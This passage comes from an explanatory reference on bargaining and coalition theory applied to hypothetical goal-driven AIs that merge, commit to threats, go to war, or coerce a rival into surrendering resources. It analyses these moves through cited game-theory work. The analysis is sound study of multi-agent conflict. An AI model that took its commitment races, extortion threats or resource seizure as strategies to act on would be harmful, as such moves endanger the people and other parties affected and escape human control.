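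In an earlier example, Alice and Bob divided 15 units of resources between their two goals. Under the Nash solution, Alice gained about 1.31 and Bob about 0.68, so Bob's weight is about 1.9 times Alice's. His higher weight doesn't mean he got the better deal, because it depends on the units he uses to measure utility. If those units were a hundred times smaller, his gain would look a hundred times larger and his weight would be a hundred times smaller, but the division of resources would be the same.

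In the wire example, gains of 120 and 180 give weights of 3 to 2. Other weights would also work, because the outcome is at a corner of the frontier. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is on a straight segment of the frontier, so only weights of 3 to 1 would work. Those weights give every point on the segment the same weighted total, so the parties would also have to specify the outcome.

### What happens without a deal

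The choice of disagreement point can matter as much as the choice of rule. If they fail to agree, the two AIs in the wire example might expect a war, a partition without trade, or a partition followed by trade that uses up a tenth of their output.

| Without a merger (paperclips, staples) | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| War: 180, 120 | 300, 300 | 308, 276 |
| Partition: 240, 160 | 300, 300 | 311, 267 |
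| Partition and trade: 288, 216 | 308, 276 | 311, 267 |

With equal weights, the paperclip AI gets 12 more crates than it would by trading separately, and the staple AI gets 84 more. The Nash solution in the last row changes these gains to 20 and 60.

The effect is clearest when two AIs divide 100 tonnes of identical metal and value every tonne equally. Both rules then give each AI what it would get without a deal, plus half of what the deal saves. Suppose the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would harm each side as much as losing 10 tonnes. War is then worth 50 tonnes to the paperclip AI and 30 to the staple AI. Peace saves 20, so they settle on 60 and 40. If the staple AI builds a weapon that would make the war 20 tonnes worse for the paperclip AI, war is worth 30 tonnes to each. They then settle on 50 each, so the staple AI gains 10 tonnes without using the weapon.

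### Bargaining from a threat

One natural disagreement point is a Nash equilibrium, in which each party chooses the best action for itself given what the other is doing. In 1953, John Nash proposed another, in which each party commits in advance to what it will do if talks fail. It chooses this action to improve its deal, even if carrying it out would be against its own interests. When neither party can improve its deal by changing its commitment, the result is the threat point. Nash derived this approach from axioms, one of which is that losing an option never helps a player.

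Treutlein gives an example in which bargaining from the threat point leaves a player worse off than not bargaining. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| $b_2$ | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If the players act separately, player 1 chooses $b_2$, player 2 chooses $a_2$, and each gets 3. The Nash solution based on this equilibrium gives each of them 4.

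But player 2 can threaten to choose $a_3$ if the talks fail. Carrying out the threat would lower player 2's payoff from 3 to 2 and player 1's from 3 to −3, so the threat point is (−3, 2). The Nash solution is then a lottery with a 75% chance of (2, 5) and a 25% chance of (4, 4), which gives expected payoffs of 2.5 to player 1 and 4.75 to player 2. Player 1 gets 5.5 more than if the threat were carried out, but less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

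Treutlein thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse such deals. Player 2 would use $a_3$ only to threaten player 1, so it has no reason to make the threat if it expects a refusal. Someone who can't credibly commit to harming themselves can't make this kind of threat, which is why Treutlein doubts that the threat point suits bargaining between humans. AIs that can show each other their code may be able to make such commitments.

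Refusing is risky, however, because it leaves player 1 with −3 if player 2 has already irreversibly committed to $a_3$. The parties may also disagree about what counts as a threat. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on what would have happened by default, which each party may see differently.

### The ROSE value

A bargaining rule could instead make threats less profitable. Treutlein suggests looking at the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed in 2022. Its basic form assumes that the parties can pay each other.

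Suppose the staple AI controls a smelter and has three options, with payoffs in tonnes of metal. The paperclip AI can only offer payment.

| Staple AI's action | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the smelter | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Work alone | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Sabotage the paperclip AI | −10 | 5 | −5 |

Sharing produces the most metal, but the staple AI prefers to work alone. Under the ROSE value, the paperclip AI gives it 2 tonnes to share, which brings its total to the 6 tonnes it could get by itself, and keeps 8. More destructive sabotage wouldn't change this split, because it depends on how much the staple AI can get for itself, not on how much harm it can do.

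The CoCo value is another rule for parties that can pay each other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on bargaining theory, explains that it starts from a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponent's. Sabotage gives the staple AI its largest lead, so the AIs bargain from that outcome and split equally the 19 tonnes they save by avoiding it. The staple AI ends up with 14.5 tonnes and the paperclip AI with −0.5. If the sabotage cost the paperclip AI another 20 tonnes, the staple AI would get 10 more.

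A simpler method would start from the staple AI working alone and split the 6 tonnes gained by sharing equally, giving the paperclip AI 5 tonnes and the staple AI 9. But suppose the staple AI had another way to work alone that also earned it 6 tonnes but left the paperclip AI with a loss of 8. By claiming to prefer this way very slightly, the staple AI could move the starting point to (−8, 6) and the equal split to 0 and 14, whereas the ROSE payments would hardly change.

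The staple AI gets none of the gain from sharing because it makes the only real decision. When both AIs have real choices, the ROSE value averages two imagined negotiations, with a different AI moving first in each. The first mover picks the action that lets it keep the most after compensating the other for cooperating. The second AI then proposes the plan with the highest total for both, guarantees the first mover that amount, and keeps the rest. If no trade can happen until both agree on a price, each AI takes the whole gain when it moves first, so averaging the two negotiations splits the gain equally.

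Conditional threats can still benefit the AI that makes them. Suppose the paperclip AI can rig the machinery so that the staple AI gets only 1 tonne unless it shares. The staple AI then does best by sharing, which gets it 4 tonnes. The paperclip AI can keep 10 of the 14 tonnes if it moves first and gets 8 if it moves second. Its average is 9 tonnes, one more than before. A harsher penalty for not sharing would not raise that average, since the staple AI would avoid the penalty by sharing.

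### When fairness rules clash

In the wire example, with war as the alternative, the paperclip AI would prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 308 crates of paperclips and 276 of staples. The staple AI would prefer the Nash solution of 300 each. If each refuses to accept less than its preferred rule gives it, the successor would have to make 308 crates of paperclips and 300 of staples, about 8 crates of paperclips more than the wire allows. The two would then go to war, with expected outputs of 180 crates of paperclips and 120 of staples, although each would get over 100 crates more than that under either rule.

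In simple models where the parties know everything about each other, they reach an efficient deal immediately (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). Neither AI is hiding anything here, but each has committed to refusing deals that it would otherwise prefer to war.

Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two views of fairness give different results, each side picks the one that favours it. He describes negotiating over a \$5 million saving with a partner 2,000 times larger than his own side.

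In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay cites research that found average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs trained separately could differ in the same way. One might learn to reject unfair offers because doing so worked against other agents in training, or because it was imitating humans who reject them.

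A party can discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests accepting an unfair offer just rarely enough that the other party doesn't gain from making it. If the paperclip AI demands its 308 crates, the staple AI could agree with 93% probability. The paperclip AI would then expect about 299 crates, slightly less than if it had accepted 300. The staple AI would expect about 265, instead of the 120 it would get from certain war. Small disagreements about fairness would then carry only a small risk of war, provided neither AI has committed to all or nothing.

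### The race to commit

An AI can gain by committing to a demand before its rival does. Suppose the paperclip AI commits to accepting no fewer than 355 crates. That leaves the staple AI 135, which is more than it expects from war, so if the staple AI has made no commitment, it does best to give in. The staple AI could instead have committed to accepting no fewer than 335 crates of staples, leaving the paperclip AI 195.

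| (paperclips, staples) | Staple AI stays flexible | Staple AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI stays flexible | 300, 300 | 195, 335 |
| Paperclip AI commits | 355, 135 | 180, 120 |

If neither can see whether the other has committed, the paperclip AI does better by committing unless it thinks the staple AI is more than 79% likely to have committed. For the staple AI, the threshold is 70%. In one equilibrium, the paperclip AI commits 70% of the time and the staple AI 79% of the time, so both commit and go to war 55% of the time.

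If one AI can commit first and show that it has, the two avoid war, but the other gets a bad deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues similarly that when AI developers try to coordinate, a follower will adapt to a visible leader, but developers in a close race may lock in incompatible choices before seeing each other's. When parties deal repeatedly, one may also accept failure for a while in the hope of better terms later. If an AI were known to ignore commitments made to exploit it, others would have no reason to race to commit first, but ignoring a commitment that is already binding would lead to war.

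### Settling terms before the stakes are known

Parties may find it easier to agree on weights before they know which weights would favour them. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that human developers have this advantage over the more capable AIs that come after them. The developers have little idea which bargaining rule would best serve their goals, but they can see that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone. Not knowing where the best deals lie also gives negotiators more reason to explore options together than to hold out for a favourite.

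Oesterheld gives an example with two agents who think alike. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite preference. Tomorrow, each can press one of two buttons on a distant cake machine. The first button sends, say, one cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 cakes to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which.

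If the agents agree today to weight their utilities equally, whoever prefers the flavour will get all the cake. If the two flavours are equally likely, and each agent values a cake of its preferred flavour at 2 and the other at 1, each expects 2 from the agreement, compared with 1.5 from keeping its own cake.

If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover will get nothing under the agreement but could have one vanilla cake by backing out. If the agents waited until then to set the weights, variance normalisation would double the strawberry lover's weight, and each would send 1.2 cakes to the other. That is worth only 1.8 to each agent, averaged over both flavours. Both therefore do better by binding themselves to equal weights before they learn the flavour, although one of them will regret it afterwards.

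## When does a smaller coalition beat a pool of everyone?

The bargaining rules in the last section assume that if one AI refuses, no one gets a deal. With three or more AIs, the others can still make a deal among themselves, and a rule that doesn't account for this may give them less than that smaller deal would.

An example constructed for this reference has three AIs, A, B and C, each holding a third of a unit of resources. Each can make its own product, worth 1 per unit to that AI and nothing to the others. A and B can also make a joint product, like the fastener in the earlier two-AI example, worth 0.8 per unit to each of them and nothing to C.

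Alone, each AI gets 0.333. If A and B merge and put their two-thirds of a unit into the joint product, each gets 0.8 × 0.667 = 0.533. If all three merge, the successor can put $x$ units into the joint product and the rest into C's product, which gives A and B $0.8x$ each and C $1 - x$. The Nash solution, measured from acting alone, maximises

$$(0.8x - 0.333)^2\,(0.667 - x),$$

which is highest at $x = 0.583$.

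| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A and B merge, C acts alone | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| All three merge (Nash solution) | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.417 |

All three would rather join the pool than act alone, but A and B do even better by pooling without C. C's extra 0.083 comes entirely from resources that A and B would otherwise spend on the joint product. C gets it only because the Nash solution, measured this way, is calculated as if C's refusal would also end the partnership between A and B.

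C would be worth including if a pool of three saved resources, such as those C and the merged pair would otherwise spend guarding against each other. Suppose the saving gives the pool 1.06 units to spend. If the parties measure their gains from acting alone, the Nash solution still gives A and B only 0.499 each, so they leave. They would stay only if the saving reached 12.5%. If the parties instead measure their gains from what happens when C is left out, the 6% saving is enough. A and B get 0.565 each and C gets 0.353, so all three gain.

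### Blocking and the core

A group, which can be a single party, blocks a proposed deal if it can do better for all its members by acting on its own. The core is the set of feasible deals that no group can block. A and B block the three-way Nash solution in the first version of the example, where the pool saves nothing. In every core deal of that version, C gets exactly 0.333. C would leave by itself if it got less, and A and B would leave together if C got more, because they would then have less than two-thirds of a unit working for them. The core still leaves A and B some room to bargain, since it contains uneven deals, such as 0.55 for A and 0.467 for B, as well as the even one.

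Blocking requires every member of the group to gain, so one indifferent member can prevent it. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which player 1 controls a switch. Player 2 wants it up, player 3 wants it down, and player 1 is satisfied either way. Players 1 and 3 could guarantee that the switch ends up down, but the outcome where player 1 turns it up is still in the core because player 1 gains nothing by joining player 3.

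Sometimes no deal is stable. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* studies coalitions of software agents that negotiate for people or companies. In one of its examples, any two of three agents can form a profitable pair, which leaves the third with nothing.

| Pair that forms | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Z and X | 1 | 0 | 2 |

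If X and Y pair up, Y can do better with Z, and Z would accept because it gets 1 instead of nothing. Z can then do better with X, and X can then do better with Y, which brings back the first pair. No deal is stable even if the agents can transfer utility to each other. Every pair has 3 to divide, so a deal that no pair would leave needs a total of at least 4.5, but the three together can produce only 3.

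Thirty AIs could form over a billion different coalitions. Many of these would achieve nothing that smaller groups inside them couldn't, and Conitzer and Sandholm showed that such coalitions can be skipped when testing whether a proposed deal is stable. Finding out whether any stable deal exists is harder. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method can grow explosively as the problem gets larger. Much of the difficulty lies in working out what all the agents could achieve together. When the input includes that information, the problem can be solved efficiently, except in a version where agents can make payments only if everyone joins.

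### What will the outsiders do?

C makes the same product whether or not A and B merge, so A and B know what they would get by leaving. Often, though, what a group would get by leaving depends on how the parties outside it react. Economists call such effects externalities, and Gutierrez and colleagues note that there is no universally accepted definition of the core when they are present.

*Coalition Formation* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) gives an example with three firms that sell the same product. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the price is 14 minus the firms' total output. If all three form a cartel and share the profit equally, each earns 12. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the others 8 each. If all three compete, each earns 9.

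Whether a firm should leave the cartel depends on what it expects the other two to do. The table shows the core under three possible assumptions, if the firms can divide the cartel's total profit of 36 however they like.

| What the other two firms do | Leaver's profit | Deals in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever hurts the leaver most | 0 | Any division of the 36 |
| Stay together and maximise their profit | 16 | None |
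| Split up and compete | 9 | Any division that gives each firm at least 9 |

The first row is the alpha-core, under which a group can block a deal only if it has a plan that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. Here the outsiders could flood the market until the price fell to cost, so no firm could block a deal that gave it nothing. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, call this prediction "clearly absurd", because the two remaining firms would have to ruin their own business to flood the market.

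Under the second assumption, every firm would demand 16, and 36 isn't enough to pay them all. The third assumption, that outsiders split up and each responds in its own interest, gives the gamma-core. In the beta-core, the outsiders first choose the harshest punishment, and the departing group then makes the best response it can. Gutierrez and colleagues propose another version, in which a group considering leaving can disregard any reaction that would make the outsiders worse off than under the original deal.

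Ray and Vohra predict how the remaining firms will react when one leaves the cartel, instead of assuming a reaction. The remaining two earn 8 each if they stay together, and either could raise its profit to 9 by breaking away. The first firm should therefore expect to earn 9, not 16, by leaving, so it does better to stay and earn 12.

Looking ahead can also justify a move that hurts at first. In another example from their 2013 survey, two players have 1 each. Player 1 can move them both to 0, and only player 2 can then move them both to 10. The original position is in the core because player 1's move leaves it worse off at first, but a player 1 that thought ahead would still make the move. An AI that hands over its factories before its partner does is in a similar situation. If player 2 could also take 20 and leave player 1 with 0, player 1 would do better to stay where it was.

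### A bargain that two of three would leave

The Nash solution can fall outside the core even when the core contains other deals. Treutlein shows this with three players who each choose one of three options. Each table cell lists what one player's choice gives to players 1, 2 and 3, and each player's total is the sum of what it gets from all three players' choices.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
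|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If the players act alone, each chooses option 1 and they get (3, 3, 3). Players 1 and 2 can instead both choose option 2, which guarantees them 5 each whatever player 3 does. The Nash solution for all three has players 1 and 2 divide their effort between options 2 and 3 and gives (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), so players 1 and 2 would do better to leave. Player 3 gains most from the bargain, although it can do very little for the others, because they give up little by helping it.

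The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. Player 3 could gain more from an ideal deal than either of the others, so the rule gives it the largest gain. With these payoffs, players 1 and 2 would get about 4.41 each, still less than 5.

If players 1 and 2 choose option 2 and player 3 chooses option 1, the outcome is (5, 5, 3). This outcome is in the core because no group can guarantee all its members more. Player 3 gets only what it would have had alone. A successor would choose this outcome if players 1 and 2 had equal weights and player 3's weight was between a third and a half of either of theirs. With equal weights for everyone, the successor would choose (4, 4, 7), and players 1 and 2 would have even more reason to leave.

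Treutlein proved that, under certain conditions, at least one deal is always in the core. The main condition, as in his theorem about common weights, is that each player's contribution adds to the others'. The theorem also assumes that players outside a departing group may form any coalitions and pursue any plan that is Pareto optimal for their coalition, but don't make threats. A group considering leaving counts on each outsider for only the least help that any such plan would provide. Under the same conditions, the alpha-core, which also allows outsiders to make threats, contains a deal too, because threats give a group even less reason to leave.

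Treutlein leaves open which stable deal the parties should choose. The theorem also doesn't cover values that don't add up across players. For simplicity, its model assumes that all players know each other's options and utility functions. The model also leaves out the costs of forming a coalition, which could make an otherwise stable deal unstable.

Whether a deal among everyone is stable also depends on what players assume the others would do without it. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who act alone get (5, 5, 15), because player 3 benefits from what the other two do for themselves. If players 1 and 2 cooperate, they get 8 each and player 3's payoff falls to 5. If player 3 assumes that the other two would act separately without a deal, it will refuse anything below 15. Players 1 and 2 will refuse anything that leaves both below 8. No outcome satisfies all three, so the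 core is empty.

To get a stable bargaining solution, Treutlein suggests giving each player a more pessimistic disagreement point, equal to the best it could do alone if the others formed whichever coalitions helped it least. This lowers player 3's fallback from 15 to 5, and (8, 8, 5) is then in the core. But the method doesn't always work. In the first example, the disagreement point is still (3, 3, 3), so players 1 and 2 would still leave the Nash solution. A disagreement point in the core does solve the problem, since no group can block a deal that gives everyone at least as much. But the parties then have to agree on a stable outcome before they start bargaining.

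### Coalitions that form one offer at a time

The core shows which deals would last, but not how the parties would reach one. Economists have modelled the bargaining as a series of offers. In Ray and Vohra's 1999 model, one party proposes a coalition that includes itself, along with a way to divide what the coalition earns. The other proposed members accept or reject in turn. If they all accept, the coalition leaves the talks and the remaining parties continue without it. If one refuses, it makes the next proposal after a delay that reduces everyone's payoffs.

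Suppose A, B and C bargain this way, and C opens by proposing the three-way Nash solution. A can refuse and propose a merger with B that gives each of them 0.533 instead of 0.467. C can't prevent this by making the first offer, unless the delay would reduce their payoffs too much.

In other cases, who gains most depends on who moves first. Ray and Vohra describe three parties that can fund something they all benefit from, such as research anyone can use. If all three contribute, each gets 1. If one drops out and the other two continue, the one that dropped out gets 2 and the others get 0.25 each. If nobody cooperates, all get 0, so the two remaining contributors, unlike the two firms left in the cartel, have no reason to split up. Each party would therefore like to move first, because the first to move can leave and collect 2, counting on the others to continue. The total then falls from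 3 to 2.5.

The two contributors could try to bring the third back with a better offer, since all three together produce more. Ray and Vohra acknowledge this objection but point out that the leaver's bargaining power comes from being outside. If it came back, one of the others might leave and gain that advantage instead.

In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) found similar failures in a model of sequential offers where coalition members can transfer utility to each other. The parties could delay agreement or settle for a coalition that was too small, even though larger coalitions always produced more in the cases they concentrated on. In some games this happened only for certain orders of proposers, and in others for every order. When bargaining produced an efficient result, the payoffs approached a point in the core as the loss from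 delay shrank. An efficient equilibrium is guaranteed when that loss is small enough and the game is strictly convex, meaning that a party adds more to a coalition the larger the coalition already is. The agents X, Y and Z don't meet this condition, because the second member of a pair adds 3 and a third member adds nothing.

A different bargaining procedure could still produce a division when the core is empty. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Bargaining and Value*, analysed a procedure that produces the Nash solution when only a deal among everyone counts. When smaller coalitions matter and the parties can transfer utility, it produces the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. For X, Y and Z this is 1 each. Any two of them could still get 1.5 each by leaving together, so the division would have to be binding.

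According to Ray and Vohra's 2013 survey, inefficient results are common when agreements are permanent and coalitions affect outsiders. Renegotiation can restore efficiency, for example when coalitions don't affect outsiders, but it doesn't always. In their framework, if there are only two parties, they reach full cooperation whenever it is better for both than acting separately.

### Merging with the most similar party first

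Two AIs with similar goals could merge and then bargain with the rest as one party. Merging helps them by giving them a better fallback than they had separately. But it can also reduce their share under the Nash solution, because they now count as one bargainer instead of two.

In the last section, the Nash solution gave two players with a shared goal two-thirds of the gain they were dividing with a third player. If they had merged first, they would have got only half, because merging would not have improved their fallback. The fallback matters more for A and B. Suppose again that a pool of all three would have 1.06 units to spend.

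| How they bargain | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| As three parties that would otherwise act alone | 0.499 | 0.437 |
| A and B merge first, then bargain with C as one party | 0.557 | 0.363 |

C has a reason to seek a three-way deal before A and B merge. A and B would accept that deal only if they didn't realise they could do better as a pair, so C may also have a reason to keep them from learning how much their goals overlap. A and B have a reason to look for each other before talking to anyone else.

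Whether an early merger closes off better deals depends on what can be changed later. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) models coalitions that can renegotiate their agreements, and separates cases where players keep bargaining after carrying out an agreement from cases where they stop. If two AIs, A and B, merge by building a successor, that successor could still merge with C later. A would find it much harder to leave and join a fourth AI with goals even closer to its own, because it would have handed over its resources and shut down or rewritten itself. A should therefore compare possible partners before it merges.

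### Ranking the possible partners

When a fixed rule determines how each group divides its gains, an agent only has to decide which group it wants to be in. Game theorists call this a hedonic game. Each agent ranks the groups it could join. A division of the agents into groups is core stable if no set of agents would all prefer to form a new group together. Merging AIs would be playing such a game if they had all accepted a rule for setting the weights, such as the Nash solution.

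In the first version of the three-AI example, A and B each rank pairing with the other first, the pool of all three second, and acting alone third. A would gain nothing from pairing with C, because they share no product, and neither would B. C prefers the pool of three to acting alone. Since A and B are each other's first choice, the only stable result is for them to merge and leave C out.

But the rankings depend on the rule. A and B rank the pool of three first when it saves 6% and the parties measure their gains from what happens without C. C might therefore get into the coalition by accepting a smaller weight.

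A hedonic game can have no stable result, as when X most wants to be with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X. Such cycles can't occur if only pairs can form and both partners always gain equally. The pair with the largest gain has no reason to separate, since neither partner could do better elsewhere. The same is true of the best pair among the remaining agents, and so on until no profitable pair is left. AIs that gained equally from shared goals would therefore pair up by similarity of goals. If one partner in each pair had more resources or a stronger bargaining position, cycles could occur again.

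Ray and Vohra describe a version of hedonic games in which an agent's payoff also depends on how outsiders are grouped, as in the cartel. Each agent then has to rank complete arrangements, including the groups it doesn't belong to. There are only five possible arrangements with three agents, but 115,975 with ten.

### The cost of including everyone

In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post about cooperation without contact, now called ECL, Lukas Gloor argued that a more inclusive compromise isn't always better, even though the largest possible coalition might seem best when no one has to build a successor or negotiate with the other members. He described the post as highly speculative.

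A coalition that includes more value systems has more agents who might help a given member, but each gives that member a smaller share of its attention. Each member also has to work out what the others want and which of them it is best placed to help, which takes much longer for three hundred value systems than for three. In Gloor's view, the gains come from shared priorities and comparative advantage, not from the number of participants.

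Suppose that understanding another party's goals uses up 2% of an AI's resources. A partner whose help is worth 10% of those resources is worth including. One whose help is worth 1% is not, even though a deal with that partner would benefit both sides if understanding each other took no effort. Gloor thought that people should cooperate mainly with value systems they already know well, partly because familiarity makes people better at helping. The result might be overlapping clusters. Four value systems could work on one shared priority and four others on a second, while a few members of each group also work on a third.

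A broad compromise can also fail members with unusual or complicated priorities, who may get nothing back for their contributions if everyone saves effort by supporting whatever most value systems favour. Gloor suggested that participants should sometimes choose a less familiar value system at random and study how to help it. This would give rare goals some attention without requiring everyone to understand every goal.

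He made an exception for reasoners with unlimited computing power. If they could effortlessly work out the ideal compromise among all value systems, including everyone would produce the largest gains, because they could find the best way to help each member in every situation. Very capable AIs might come closer to this than humans, so the effort of understanding many partners may limit their coalitions less.

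Computing power would not by itself get C into a pool with A and B, however, because they already know exactly what C wants.

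## How can a coalition shut out a rival?

When A and B merge without C, C keeps its third of the resources and continues to make its own product. A coalition can leave an outsider much worse off than that, either by harming it as a side effect of cooperating or by taking what it holds.

### Giving a rival no weight

The mildest way to exclude a rival is to leave its goals out of the joint objective. The successor that A and B build maximises $u_A + u_B + 0 \times u_C$. C still gets 0.333 and misses only the extra 0.083 it would have gained by joining the pool.

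A successor that gives C a weight of zero ignores C's losses, however large. Only a hostile successor, one that gives C a negative weight, would spend resources on reducing C's output. Suppose a new smelting method is worth 0.001 more to each of A and B, but its fumes ruin half of C's metal. The successor with a weight of zero for C adopts the method because it counts the combined gain of 0.002 and ignores C's loss of 0.167. If C's weight were just over 1% of A's or B's, the successor would keep the old method.

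With such a small weight, C would still get none of the successor's metal. Each unit of metal used for the joint product adds 1.6 to the objective, so the successor would make C's product only if C's weight were above 1.6. As with the two AIs that cared only about reaching a target, a positive weight can yield no resources, but it can still protect C from careless harm.

### Harm as a side effect

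Two players can hurt a third just by cooperating, as in Treutlein's earlier example with an empty core. Each cell below lists the payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 from one player's choice.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the players act alone, each chooses option 1, and the totals are (5, 5, 15). If players 1 and 2 both switch to option 2, which serves a goal they share, the totals become (8, 8, 5). For instance, players 1 and 2 might make paperclips and staples by methods that leave scrap for player 3, then switch to making a fastener they both value, which leaves no scrap.

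If players 1 and 2 both choose option 3, everyone does better than by acting alone, with totals of (6, 6, 17). But players 1 and 2 would turn this deal down, since they can get 8 each without player 3's help.

No stable deal gives everyone at least the original payoffs. For player 3 to get 15, the other two have to produce 10 for it, and they can then have at most about 12.7 between them. If one of them got 8, the other would get less than its original 5 and would do better alone. If neither got 8, the two would leave together. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the payoffs from acting alone as the disagreement point.

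Player 3 is in a weak position because nothing it can do benefits the others. If it could give them something all three valued equally, it could offer each slightly more than 2 to choose option 3. It would gain from offering any amount below 6 each, since giving 6 each would leave it with the same 5 it gets when they ignore it. It would therefore end up with between 5 and 13, below its original 15.

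A successor built by players 1 and 2 would choose option 3 if it gave player 3 more than a third of the weight it gave each of them. With less than a third, it would choose option 2, just as it would if player 3 had no weight.

### Taking what the rival holds

A and B could also attack C. Suppose they would win with a probability of 0.9, the war would destroy a tenth of all resources, and the winner would take the rest. A and B would put everything they won into their joint product, worth 0.8 per unit to each, so each expects

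$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.648.$$

C expects $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. A and B would get only 0.533 each by leaving C alone, so they prefer war.

A peaceful deal could avoid the destruction. If C keeps a share $s$ of the resources and A and B use the rest, A and B each get $0.8(1 - s)$. They prefer this to war if $s$ is below 0.19, and C prefers it if $s$ is above 0.09, so any peaceful deal leaves C with less than the third it held before A and B allied. If A and B bargain as one party and split equally with C the tenth of the resources that war would destroy, C keeps 0.14.

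| Arrangement | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B merge and leave C alone | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| A and B attack C | 0.648 | 0.09 |
| C gives up resources to avoid war | 0.688 | 0.14 |

C can lose most of its resources here without a fight. The deal also has to be a treaty, because no weight in the joint objective would make the successor give C exactly 14%. The successor would give C nothing at any weight below 1.6 and everything at any weight above it.

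A lower weight could still keep C safe. If C's weight were at least 0.95 times A's, the harm to C from a war would outweigh what A and B gained, so the successor would prefer leaving C alone to attacking it, although it still wouldn't make any of C's product.

Without any weight, C has to rely on making an attack unprofitable. A and B would leave C alone if their chance of winning were below 74%, or if the war would destroy more than 26% of all resources. C might ensure that much destruction by rigging its own resources to become useless if it loses. If the fighting destroyed a tenth of everything and C then wrecked what remained of its third, the winners would have 0.6 units left. A and B would expect $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.432$ each, less than the 0.533 they get in peace.

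C would have difficulty making A and B believe its threat to wreck its metal, because it gains nothing by doing so once it has lost. It might convince them if it could show them the program controlling the stock. The version of the core that Gutierrez and colleagues proposed would let A and B disregard the threat, since carrying it out leaves C worse off than it was originally. But that test is poorly suited to seizure, because once A and B have attacked, C may have no response that restores its original position. A and B could then disregard even ordinary resistance.

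### Can the rival tempt a member away?

C's other obvious defence is to offer A or B a better deal. This always works in a game where any two of three parties can take everything and divide it as they like. Let the shares be $a$, $b$ and $c$, adding up to 1. No pair would break up the deal only if

$$a + b \geq 1, \qquad b + c \geq 1, \qquad a + c \geq 1.$$

Adding these gives $2(a + b + c) \geq 3$, but the shares total only 1, so the core is empty, as it was for agents X, Y and Z.

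If A and B take half each, C can offer A 0.6 to change sides and keep 0.4 for itself. Whichever party is left out can always offer one of the other two a larger share.

Shared goals can remove this defence. Suppose any two of A, B and C would have the same 90% chance of beating the third, with the same destruction. A and C have no joint product, so they would have to divide their winnings, which have an expected total of 0.81. If A and B are planning a war against C, that war would give A and C an expected 0.738 between them. C can offer A 0.69 to switch sides and keep 0.12, which would leave both better off.

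But C can't improve on the peaceful deal in the same way. A and C together already get $0.688 + 0.14 = 0.828$, more than the 0.81 they could expect by turning on B. The same is true of every peaceful deal in the range from 0.09 to 0.19, as long as A and B use everything else for their joint product. So even though C can break up the plan for a war, A and B can still use the threat of one to take most of C's resources.

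A member that looks ahead may also refuse a tempting offer. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) studied contests in which the stronger side takes what it wants without a fight and nothing is destroyed. A group's power is its members' total wealth plus each member's fixed strength, which doesn't depend on wealth. Anyone who would neither gain nor lose from a change stays out of it.

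Suppose there is one unit of wealth and each of three agents has a fixed strength of 2. Any two can overpower the third even if it owns everything, so the core is again empty. A and B each hold half the wealth, and C offers A 0.6 to join it against B. The plan would succeed because A and C together have a power of 4.5 against B's 2.5. That would leave C with 0.4 and B with nothing. B and C could then join forces with a power of 4.4 against A's 2.6, take everything and split it equally, leaving A with nothing instead of the secure half it had before accepting C's offer.

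This suggests that the half-and-half splits could last, although none of them is in the core. Game theorists call a group of outcomes a stable set if no outcome in the group overturns another and every outcome outside it is overturned by one inside it. Kerber and colleagues proved that when the core is empty in their three-agent game, the only possible stable set contains the three half-and-half splits, each of which leaves one agent with nothing.

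If C offered A exactly half, A would be indifferent between the two partners and would stay out. C would then have to take B's half alone, with a power of 2 against B's 2.5. If C's fixed strength exceeded B's by more than half a unit, C would succeed and the game would have no stable set. Smaller differences in strength don't affect the equal splits.

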